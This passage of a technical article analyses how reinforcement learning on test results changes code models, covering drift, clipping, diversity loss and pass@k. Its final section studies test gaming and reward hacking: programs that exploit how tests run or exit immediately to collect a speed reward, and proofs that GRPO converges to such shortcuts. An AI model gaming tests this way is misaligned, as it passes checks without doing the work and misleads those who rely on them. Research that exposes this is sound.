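In that case, the drift is the 0.43 nats per program calculated earlier for GRPO alone, and 7.8 nats with supervised training. Filtering out every failing program would require a drift of at least 0.52 nats, so GRPO alone moved the model most of that distance but gained only eight percentage points. With supervised training, the model moved as far as it would have if it wrote only a kind of program that the base model produces once in 2,400 attempts.

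Even the GRPO-only drift is about 30 times the minimum of 0.013 nats. The real gap may be smaller because the problems differ in difficulty. Drift should exceed the minimum by some amount, since GRPO also reinforces features that no test checks and the graded reward can favor programs that pass only some tests.

### Which problems drive the shift

GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples that all pass or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the group has G samples, the chance of such a uniform group under a binary reward is

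p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate on the problem | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 70% or 30% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The signal from mixed groups is much more even. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to almost exactly G, the group size, whether one sample passed or half of them did. By that measure, a problem's share of the training signal depends only on how often its groups are mixed. With groups of eight, a problem contributes 99 percent of the time if its pass rate is 50 percent, 57 percent of the time if it is 90 percent, and 8 percent of the time if it is 99 percent.

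Problems that the model solves some of the time cause most of the shift. The changes also affect its output on other problems, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. As training succeeds, more problems reach pass rates near 100 percent and stop contributing, which slows the drift even without a KL penalty.

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500 MBPP problems with a binary reward. In 41.2 percent of the groups of sampled solutions, all the solutions passed or all failed, so the group gave no signal. The model solved 76.9 percent of the test problems before training and 83.7 percent after. If every training problem had a pass rate of 76.9 percent, only 12 percent of groups of eight, the size used in their mathematics experiments, would give no signal, and at 83.7 percent, 24 percent would. The pass rates must therefore have varied widely, with many problems that the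 model almost always or almost never solved. Given the high average, most of the groups without a signal probably contained only passing solutions.

Their remedy adds made-up rewards to a uniform group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Suppose all eight programs pass and the method adds six made-up rewards, spaced evenly from 6/7 down to 1/7. The mean drops from 1 to 0.79, and each real program receives an advantage of +0.73 instead of 0. If all eight programs fail, the made-up rewards are small positive numbers, and each real program receives −0.73. The made-up rewards have no corresponding programs, so they change the model only through these advantages.

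This cut the share of MBPP groups without a signal to 18.5 percent and raised pass@1 from 83.7 to 86.7 percent, averaged over three seeds. The treatment of uniform groups was the only planned difference from GRPO, so the comparison isolates its effect. But He and colleagues did not measure drift, and the method could well increase it. They prove that the average update from an all-pass group raises the model's chance of passing. When the model already solves a problem almost every time, that chance can hardly rise, so the average update is close to zero and a single group mostly reinforces whichever passing programs were sampled.

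He and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time on mathematics problems. Increasing the group size from 2 to 8 cut the share of groups without a signal from 52 to 20 percent, with smaller gains beyond 6. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut that share from 46 to 8 percent, but accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. A high temperature produces more mixed groups, and therefore more updates, but it also lowers the quality of the samples.

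Developers can also discard uniform groups and sample new problems until the batch is full. In a mathematics experiment by He and colleagues, this required 1.8 times as much sampling as ordinary GRPO. Every group in the batch then moves the model, so 500 steps with resampling don't contain the same amount of training as 500 steps without it.

### How clipping limits each update

GRPO applies clipping, its brake on each batch of updates, to every token separately. For each one, it maximizes

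min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the sample's advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the sample. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the limits with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. If the program did well, the expression stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so it no longer raises the token's probability. If the program did badly, the expression stops lowering the token's probability once ρ falls to 0.8.

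The limits are relative to a token's current probability, so the upper one mostly affects rare tokens. Training stops pushing a token up from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. If each batch raised a token only to its limit, it would take about 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, or about 16 with an upper limit of 1.28 times the current probability. In practice, a large step can carry a token's probability past the limit, and updates for other tokens can also change it.

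A 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. It also omits the KL penalty, replaces groups in which every sample gets the same reward, and gives every token in the batch equal weight. Comparing DAPO with ordinary GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the higher limit.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the upper limit separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics twice with the DAPO recipe, once with a limit of 1.2 and once with 1.28. Training with 1.2 changed the model's predictions at fewer positions in the text, but the largest changes were larger. With 1.28, the change was spread over more positions, and the model's top choice was more often a token that the base model had given a low probability.

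The higher limit also left more entropy at the positions that changed most, which fits the arithmetic above. Under the usual limit, common tokens can gain probability freely while rare ones gain it slowly, so the distribution tends to narrow. According to Meng and colleagues, DAPO's developers had seen entropy collapse under the usual limit and rise steadily under the higher one. All of these results come from mathematics tasks.

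The effect of a given ε also depends on how many updates a developer makes per batch. Clipping does nothing on the first update, because the model has not changed since it wrote the samples and every ρ equals 1. Meng and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, so clipping could affect the last 15. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors with the same two limits as DAPO, but they made only two updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the second.

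### Most tokens hardly change

The same overall drift can come from small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places. Meng and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-32B, again after training on mathematics. At each position in the trained model's answers, they compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. It is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

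They compared DAPO with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restricts updates more tightly, on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME 2024.

| Measure | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | over 98% | over 83% |
| New top choice already among the base model's top three, at strongly changed positions | over 90% | over 80% |
| Accuracy of the base model | 8.2% | 8.2% |
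| Accuracy of the trained model | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Trained model's tokens needed to lift the base model to about the trained accuracy | 38 per answer (3.9%) | 280 per answer (7.8%) |
| Base model's tokens needed to undo the gain | 29 per answer (5%) | 173 per answer (10.1%) |

The last two rows come from a token-swapping test. As the base model wrote an answer, a program compared its next-token distribution with the trained model's at each position. If the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model supplied that token and the base model continued from there. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied tokens at the high-divergence positions. The counts leave out cases where both models chose the same token.

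With enough swaps, the mixed model must reach the trained model's accuracy, because at a threshold of zero it would be the trained model. The finding is that so few swaps were enough. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, which suggests that the gain came from many small choices rather than a single decisive one. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a reader but led to different answers.

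Change was greatest near the beginning of an answer, where the model picks an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Numbers and operators mostly stayed the same. Where DAPO changed the distribution strongly, only about 5 percent of the trained model's top choices had a probability below 0.01 under the base model. Training mostly shifted probability among continuations that were already plausible, which is consistent with an update rule that reinforces only what the model samples.

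Drift adds up over tokens, so it can be large even when few positions change. If a 1,000-token answer changes by 0.3 nats at each of 20 positions and not at all elsewhere, 98 percent of the positions are unchanged and the average drift is only 0.006 nats per token, but the whole answer drifts by 6 nats.

The gap between DAPO and SimpleRL has no single cause. The recipes differ in their limits, penalties and training data. DAPO also produced a much more accurate model, and a larger gain in accuracy requires more drift under any recipe. Only the experiment with the two upper limits isolates the effect of one setting.

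Supervised training changed far more positions, throughout the answer. Meng and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 42,000 examples derived from DeepSeek-R1, going through the set five times. That run differs from the DAPO run in both data and method. In a comparison with equal amounts of data and numbers of steps, supervised training changed the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and those of the 7-billion-parameter model almost seven times as much.

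This agrees with Batjargal and Tomuro's code experiment, where the supervised phase caused most of the drift. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of programs the model already writes, while supervised training can use target programs the model would almost never write, such as the MBPP solution to a problem it failed on every attempt.

Training may change a model's predictions at only a few positions in code too, since syntax and earlier variable names leave little choice at many positions. But Meng and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, and a model has less room to recover from a different early choice in a program than in a long chain of reasoning.

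### Training without a KL penalty

Training without a KL penalty doesn't by itself cause a large shift. The DAPO model was trained without one, and its distribution still barely changed at more than 83 percent of token positions. Each update started from the model's own samples, clipping limited the size of the update, and groups whose samples all received the same reward contributed nothing. However, none of these limits the total change over a long training run.

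Studies that train code models without the penalty tend to report how many problems the model solves rather than how far its output distribution moved. The table compares four studies that used rewards from running code.

| Study | Model and task | Reward | KL penalty | Drift in the main results | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batjargal and Tomuro, GRPO only | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, MBPP | share of tests passed, minus penalties | β = 0.02 | 0.0024 nats, probably per token | HumanEval: 79.6% before and after |
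| Batjargal and Tomuro, with supervised training | the same | the same | β = 0.03 | 0.0822 nats, probably per token | HumanEval: 79.6% to 77.1% |
| He and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | binary | none | none | MBPP: 76.9% to 83.7% |
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B, programs for graphics processors | 0.3 for a correct program, plus its speedup | none | none | tasks solved within 16 attempts: 56% to 82% |
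| Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Python | tests, syntax, style and data flow | yes | none | MBPP: 46.0% to 65.3% |

Baronio and colleagues set β to zero so that the model could move freely away from its starting point. In each attempt, the model wrote and revised a program over up to eight rounds. The starting model succeeded in 11 percent of its attempts and the trained model in 46 percent, which requires a drift of at least 0.39 nats per attempt. The actual drift may be much larger, because the reward also favored faster programs and an attempt can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

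The fourth study, *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026), reported the largest gain on MBPP. Its reward combined test results, a syntax check, a style checker, a data-flow comparison and a KL penalty, and it assigned credit to individual tokens where possible. The study shows little about any one setting because it compared the model only before and after this training and left the separate effects to future work.

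*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) varied only the penalty, training models with β = 0 and β = 0.005. The small penalty moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the rewards came from the model's own confidence rather than from tests. Rewarding confidence directly encourages the model to concentrate its probability, so the penalty has more to counteract than under a test reward.

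In the Lean experiments described earlier, where the reward is closer to a test reward, a KL penalty preserved coverage but reduced the gain in pass@1. Whether code models face the same trade-off depends partly on how much incorrect code passes their tests, since an incorrect Lean proof can't pass the checker.

Developers who want to keep a penalty while the model continues to improve can reset the reference. They replace the frozen base model in the penalty with a copy of the current model and continue training. If each stage reaches the ideal optimum, the formula for the tilted distribution implies that each stage multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so n stages multiply them by e^(n/β). This is equivalent to training to the optimum once with a penalty of β/n.

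With β = 0.51 and a base validity rate of 56 percent, validity rises to 90 percent after the first stage and 98.5 percent after the second. Over the second stage, the KL from the original model rises from 0.28 to 0.50 nats. But the second-stage penalty measures the KL from the new reference, the first-stage model, which is only 0.06 nats. A training log that records this KL understates the total drift, so to compare runs with and without resets, both must be measured against the original base model.

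## Do models trained on tests write fewer kinds of correct program?

Training on test results can reduce the variety of a model's programs by eliminating wrong programs, as intended, and by making the correct ones more alike. A diversity score computed over all outputs doesn't separate these two effects.

Suppose a base model solves a problem with a loop 25 percent of the time and with recursion 25 percent of the time, and its other programs are each wrong in a different way. Diversity here is the chance that two samples are of different kinds.

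| Model | Loop | Recursion | Wrong | Diversity, all programs | Diversity, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Narrowed model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The filtered model has 43 percent less total diversity than the base model, but its correct programs are as varied as the base model's. In the narrowed model, total diversity falls by 0.695. Diversity among correct programs falls by 0.32, which is 46 percent of the total drop, and the rest comes from removing errors.

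### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both losses in Olmo 3, a family of language models with published weights and training data. They compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, three of them about code, and drew 16 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The versions come from three training routes that start from the same pretrained model:

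- Think: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct: the same three stages with data from a wider range of sources, starting from the fine-tuned Think model.
- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix.

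The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity by using a neural network to convert each output into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and averaging the distances between embeddings for the same prompt. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
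|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed far more diversity than reinforcement learning did. The choice of data seems to matter, since fine-tuning on the broader Instruct data restored a median of 40 percent of the diversity that the Think data had removed. Retraining a narrowed model on other data might also restore some diversity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the Instruct data being broader.

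The 93 percent partly reflects how little the RL-Zero models learned, since a model that has hardly changed keeps its variety. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model and 93 percent for Think.

RL-Zero-Code kept 88 percent of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with about 95 percent for the version trained on mathematics and 99 percent for the one trained on instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail rewards from running code narrow a model more than other rewards do. But the version trained on a general mix kept slightly less, about 87 percent, and a second code version, trained for more steps, was more diverse than RL-Zero-Code on all eight tasks outside code and reasoning. If the code reward caused the narrowing, longer training should have reduced diversity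 further.

### Variety among Olmo 3's correct programs

Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the programs that passed their tests. For code, they used embeddings from a network trained on code and a syntax-tree comparison that scores two programs 0 if they share all their subtrees and 1 if they share none. The RL-Zero row shows the code version with the longer training.

| Model | HumanEval: pass rate | Embedding diversity | Tree diversity | MBPP: pass rate | Embedding diversity | Tree diversity |
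|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 18% | 0.168 | 0.590 | 19% | 0.310 | 0.927 |
| RL-Zero-Code, longer training | 67% | 0.124 | 0.576 | 25% | 0.249 | 0.895 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 91% | 0.116 | 0.527 | 40% | 0.124 | 0.533 |
| Think, final | 91% | 0.126 | 0.531 | 44% | 0.130 | 0.590 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 63% | 0.167 | 0.591 | 32% | 0.179 | 0.683 |
| Instruct, final | 81% | 0.142 | 0.593 | 38% | 0.118 | 0.693 |

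Reinforcement learning starting from the pretrained model made correct programs on MBPP only slightly more alike, and tree diversity fell from 0.927 to 0.895. Tree diversity was 0.533 after supervised fine-tuning on the Think data. The later stages of the Think and Instruct routes raised it a little, although embedding diversity fell in the Instruct route.

The HumanEval rows are less reliable. The pretrained model's pass rate is 18 percent in this comparison but 1.6 percent in the study's table of pass@k results, where even 16 attempts produce a correct program only 14 percent of the time. The two pass rates can't both be right if they describe the same programs and tests. Passages matching the fine-tuning data also covered 22 to 30 percent of HumanEval's test text, compared with about 1 percent of MBPP's.

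Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38 percent of the total loss in diversity on MBPP, and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, to correct programs becoming more alike. Their table supports the HumanEval figure but gives a higher share for MBPP. For the final Instruct model, general-purpose embedding diversity on MBPP fell by 0.222 among all programs and by 0.138 among correct ones, which is 62 percent of the total loss. With either MBPP figure, the removal of incorrect programs explains most of the loss on HumanEval and a smaller share on MBPP.

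All these comparisons score each model only on problems it solved at least twice in 16 attempts, so the set of problems differs between models. A weak model's score covers mostly easy problems, which may allow fewer kinds of solution.

The low temperature also affects diversity. Across all MBPP outputs, the pretrained model had an embedding diversity of 0.431 at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0, but only 0.291 at the study's settings. RL-Zero-Code scored 0.238, so the change in sampling settings reduced diversity more than reinforcement learning did.

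### When a model stops solving some problems

Training can also make correct programs so rare on some problems that the model almost never solves them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this by comparing pass@k before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew.

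For code, Yue and colleagues tested two public models. CodeR1-Zero started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The main benchmark was LiveCodeBench, with 279 competition problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and they also tested CodeR1-Zero on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They report the code results as curves without exact values, but the curves show the same pattern as the math results. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

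A model's average pass@1 can rise while its pass@128 falls if training makes rare successes on hard problems even rarer. If the success rate on a hard problem falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, pass@128 on that problem falls from 92 to 12 percent. The drop in pass@1 is less than 2 percentage points, which gains on easier problems can outweigh in the average. Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift in mathematics, where training increased both the number of problems with a success rate near 100 percent and the number with no successes.

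They also tested two remedies on math problems. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its entropy matched the base model's, raised pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The much stronger penalty in the Lean experiments described earlier preserved coverage, so the effect may depend on the penalty's weight and on how far training has gone.

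Yue and colleagues conclude that current training with verifiable rewards does not give models fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Their evidence that trained models rarely solve problems the base model can't is stronger than their evidence about where the solutions come from. To show that the base model could already have written the trained model's answers, they measured how probable those answers were under the base model, but on only two math problems. They also acknowledge that even random text would eventually solve a problem given enough attempts, so comparing the two models is informative only for a practical number of attempts.

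*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title, that such training can take models beyond the base model. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easy to hard. It could in principle help with the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on hard ones until some samples pass and training can reinforce them.

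*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a general loss of coverage in code. It compares Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B before and after training them with a reward for passing tests, using MBPP and two sets of competition problems, Code-Contest and TACO. Across 2,745 model-problem pairs, pass@100 rose in 24.5 percent and fell in 5.6 percent, with an average gain of 10.6 points.

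The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Le Bronnec and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best pass@10 on separate problems, which favors versions that still solve many problems. Coverage can also rise when a model starts out failing for reasons that are easy to fix. With the longer code training, Olmo 3's pass@16 on HumanEval rose from 14.0 to 89.6 percent, but on MBPP it fell from 54.0 to 53.2 percent. A jump that large on only one of two similar benchmarks suggests training mainly fixed something like the format of the answers.

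### Why high pass@k doesn't mean high diversity

In the same experiments by Le Bronnec and colleagues, the programs became more alike in 57 percent of the pairs and more varied in 36 percent, even though average pass@100 rose. Pass@k and diversity can move in opposite directions because pass@k on a problem depends only on the model's validity rate on that problem, not on how many different correct programs it writes. For example, a model that writes the same correct program every time has a pass@k of 100 percent and no diversity.

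On MBPP, the final Think model had the highest pass@16 of Olmo 3's three main versions (58.0 percent), but its correct programs had the lowest tree diversity (0.590). The pretrained model had a pass@16 of 54.0 percent and a tree diversity of 0.927. The final Instruct model had almost the same pass@16 as the pretrained model (53.2 percent) but a lower tree diversity (0.693).

The crossing curves found by Yue and colleagues therefore show that trained models no longer solve some problems they could solve before training. The curves can't show whether the correct programs for the remaining problems have become more alike. That similarity would matter if the tests are incomplete or a user wants to choose the fastest or clearest of several solutions.

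Training for pass@k can still preserve variety indirectly. In its basic form, one method that Le Bronnec and colleagues tested gives a program credit only if it is the only correct one in its group. When two samples pass, neither gets credit, so repeating what already works is rewarded less. This training increased diversity in 67 percent of the pairs.

### A reward for different programs

Le Bronnec and colleagues then rewarded variety directly, using JPlag, a code plagiarism detector. JPlag compares the structure of programs and largely ignores variable names, formatting and comments. It gave a similarity of 1.00 to two programs that differed mainly in their variable names, although fewer than half of their tokens matched.

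The reward for a group of samples from the same prompt is

number of correct programs + λ · (1 − average JPlag similarity of all pairs)

where λ sets the weight of diversity. Each program's share of the diversity reward is the group's diversity with that program minus its diversity without it. The definition simplifies to

2 (s − sᵢ) / (n − 2)

Here n is the group size, s is the average similarity of all pairs in the group, and sᵢ is the average similarity of program i to the others.

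Suppose three of four programs are copies, with a similarity of 1, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity over all six pairs is 0.6. The fourth program gets a diversity credit of +0.4, and each copy gets −0.13. In a group of 32, the size used for MBPP, the unusual program would get only 0.027 for the same gap in similarity, so λ has to be fairly large to have much effect. Le Bronnec and colleagues chose λ for MBPP from 1, 2, 4 and 6 according to pass@10 on separate problems.

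The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 500 MBPP test problems, after training on 374 others. PKPO is a variant of pass@k training that averages credit over many subsets of a group.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity, all | JPlag diversity, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 72.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% | 0.301 | 0.275 |
| Pass@k training | 73.6% | 87.8% | 92.9% | 0.389 | 0.355 |
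| PKPO | 72.5% | 86.5% | 92.2% | 0.462 | 0.432 |
| Tests and JPlag diversity | 93.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.822 | 0.811 |

The correct programs became more varied, so the higher diversity didn't come only from wrong ones. JPlag diversity probably overstates the gain because the training rewarded it. An embedding-based estimate of the number of different programs, which the training didn't reward, rose less, from 1.23 to 1.82.

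Over five training runs, average pass@1 was 89.8 percent with the JPlag reward and 72.3 percent with tests only. PKPO averaged 79.0 percent, but the JPlag reward's gain over it is less certain because both methods varied by about 8 points from run to run.

The large rise in pass@1 from a diversity reward is surprising, since the test reward alone already favors the highest possible pass rate. The extra reward may have helped the model find passing programs for more training problems. Some incorrect programs may also have passed, because MBPP has only three tests per problem. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exploit incomplete tests, and they didn't check the MBPP programs against a larger test suite.

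The gains were smaller on competition problems. For Qwen3-4B on TACO, the JPlag reward raised pass@1 from 24.0 to 27.4 percent and pass@100 from 48.9 to 60.2 percent. For Olmo3-7B, it barely changed either measure on Code-Contest or TACO.

### Why an entropy bonus did little

An entropy bonus, a more familiar way to encourage variety, rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared it with other diversity rewards for Qwen3-4B on MBPP, using a separate run rewarded only for passing tests as the baseline.

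| Added to the test reward | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 0.301 |
| Entropy bonus | 74.3% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 0.302 |
| Embedding diversity | 76.3% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 0.285 |
| Fewer shared tokens | 86.5% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 0.457 |
| JPlag diversity | 93.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.822 |

The entropy bonus may have been too weak to change the programs. A model can also raise its entropy by varying names and comments without writing a different solution, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because the variety of tokens didn't rise either.

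Rewarding samples for sharing fewer tokens worked much better, even though a model can earn that reward by renaming variables. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the samples in a group with one another, however similarity is measured. Raising the tests-only model's sampling temperature from 1 to 2 had a smaller effect, increasing pass@100 from 90.0 to 92.4 percent and JPlag diversity from about 0.30 to 0.42.

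When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the test reward and rewarded only JPlag diversity, diversity rose quickly but the pass rate collapsed. The diversity reward credits any unusual program, whether or not it works, and there are far more ways to write a wrong program than a correct one.

### Rewarding different partial solutions

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety by keeping the parts of a reward, such as individual test results, separate. The model writes three answers in one response, so it can see its earlier attempts and try something else. The method draws random weights for the parts of the reward, takes the best answer's score under those weights, and averages this over many draws.

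Suppose there are two tests, and program A passes only the first while program B passes only the second. A set of three copies of A has an average score of 0.5, while a set containing both A and B averages 0.75, because the better of the two counts in each draw. This scoring therefore favors keeping partial solutions that fail in different ways, which may later lead to a complete one.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with this method and with GRPO, then compared the two models on LiveCodeBench. The GRPO model had the higher pass@1, but the model trained with the new method overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They also ran both models in a search program that repeatedly revises earlier solutions, on 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the model trained with the new method kept solving additional problems, while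 the GRPO model stopped improving early.

However, this reward does little to encourage variety among correct programs. A program that passes every test scores 1 whatever the weights, so three identical correct programs receive the same reward as three different ones.

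## What does the shift favour when the tests accept wrong programs?

Pass-or-fail training favours any program the verifier accepts, correct or not. A wrong program can pass because the tests miss a case, like the function that fails only when the largest number appears twice. It can also pass through test gaming, which means exploiting the way the tests run without attempting the task. Both kinds of wrong program get the same reward as a correct one, and in the filtered model the probability of a gaming program rises by exactly the same factor as that of a correct program.

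### Why hard problems carry the risk

Suppose the base model writes a correct program for some problem with probability c and a gaming program with probability g, and the tests accept both and nothing else. In the filtered model, the share of gaming programs is

g / (c + g)

In the table, g is one in 10,000. The figures are calculated from the formulas for the filtered model and the tilted distribution, not measured in an experiment.

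| Base model solves the task | Gaming programs in the filtered model | Drift to full validity (nats) | Pass rate at the optimum with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10 samples | 0.1% | 2.3 | 94% |
| once in 100 | 1% | 4.6 | 60% |
| once in 10,000 | 50% | 8.5 | 2.9% |
| once in a million | 99% | 9.2 | 1.5% |

The same rare habit of gaming the tests is harmless on an easy problem but produces most of the accepted programs on a hard one. A KL penalty doesn't change the share of accepted programs that game the tests, because training with the penalty still multiplies the probability of every accepted program by the same factor. At β = 0.2, the model in the last row passes only 1.5 percent of the time, but 99 percent of those passes are still gaming. A penalty strong enough to keep gaming rare on a hard problem also keeps the model from learning to solve it.

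GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens even this protection. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the division cuts the effective penalty weight to a hundredth of β. At the ideal optimum for the last row, almost 100 percent of programs then count as valid, but nearly all of those game the tests.

Training can reinforce a gaming program only after the model samples one, but the same trick may work on every problem that uses the same test software, while a correct solution usually works on only one problem. If a training set has 10,000 problems like the one in the last row and the model writes 16 programs for each, it will produce about 16 gaming programs and 0.16 correct ones. Each gaming program would probably be the only success in its group, with an advantage of +3.87, and all 16 would reinforce much the same behaviour.

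### A shortcut that always passes

Real training can also end with far more gaming than the filtered model has. In the second row of the table, an honest attempt passes 1 percent of the time and a gaming attempt always passes. If a network could learn only how often to try each approach, it would earn the most reward by gaming every time, even though gaming makes up 1 percent of the filtered model's output.

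In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with three possible actions: a shortcut that always earns a reward, an honest action that earns one with probability ρ, and an action that never does. They prove that if ρ is below 1, GRPO with the sampling noise averaged out always ends up choosing the shortcut, however rare it was at the start. In one worked case, the honest action succeeded about 90 percent of the time and started nine times as common as the shortcut. It became more common at first, but the shortcut then overtook it and made up 99 percent of choices after about 10,000 steps.

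The proof keeps ρ fixed, but real training also raises it by making honest attempts more successful. If ρ reaches 1, the action that is more likely at the start eventually dominates. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the model learns to solve the problems before the shortcut becomes common.

Li and colleagues also built a shortcut into code training by adding a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds to the reward for passing all tests. No correct program ran that fast, so a correct program and one that exited immediately received the same total reward.

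| Model and reward | Programs finishing within 3 ms | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 64.1% | 17.6% |
| Tests only | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Tests plus speed | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Speed rewarded only if the tests pass | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.7% | 45.9% |
| Tests only | 25.5% | 59.3% |
| Tests plus speed | 91.4% | 10.8% |
| Speed rewarded only if the tests pass | 27.7% | 58.5% |

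The shortcut was artificial, and very fast programs were common from the start. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding right and wrong programs equally can erase an ability the model already had.

Giving the speed reward a small weight doesn't reliably fix the problem, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If one of eight programs exits immediately and none passes the tests, that program has an advantage of +2.65 whether the speed reward is 1 or 0.01. In the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues, a smaller weight sometimes prevented the takeover but in other runs only delayed it. Rewarding speed only when the tests pass worked in both code models, but it relies on tests that reject programs that game the reward.

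### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs, which pushes a model away from valid solutions. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, but the tests accept a correct program only if it gives a function a particular name, as a tenth of correct programs do. The filtered model uses that name every time. It drifts 3.9 nats from the base model, compared with 1.6 for tests that accept every correct program, and the extra 2.3 nats do not improve correctness.

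Rejecting correct programs also makes gaming more likely to dominate. If the base model solves a task once in 100 samples and games the tests once in 10,000, gaming makes up about 1 percent of accepted programs when the tests accept every correct program. That share rises to 50 percent when the tests reject 99 percent of the correct programs. If they reject all of them, only gaming earns a reward.

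OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how common such flaws can be. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, in which a model has to fix a reported problem without seeing the tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of them:

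- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One test imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task did not ask for.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16 percent, are flawed, even though three experts had screened each task for these flaws in 2024. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are also broken.

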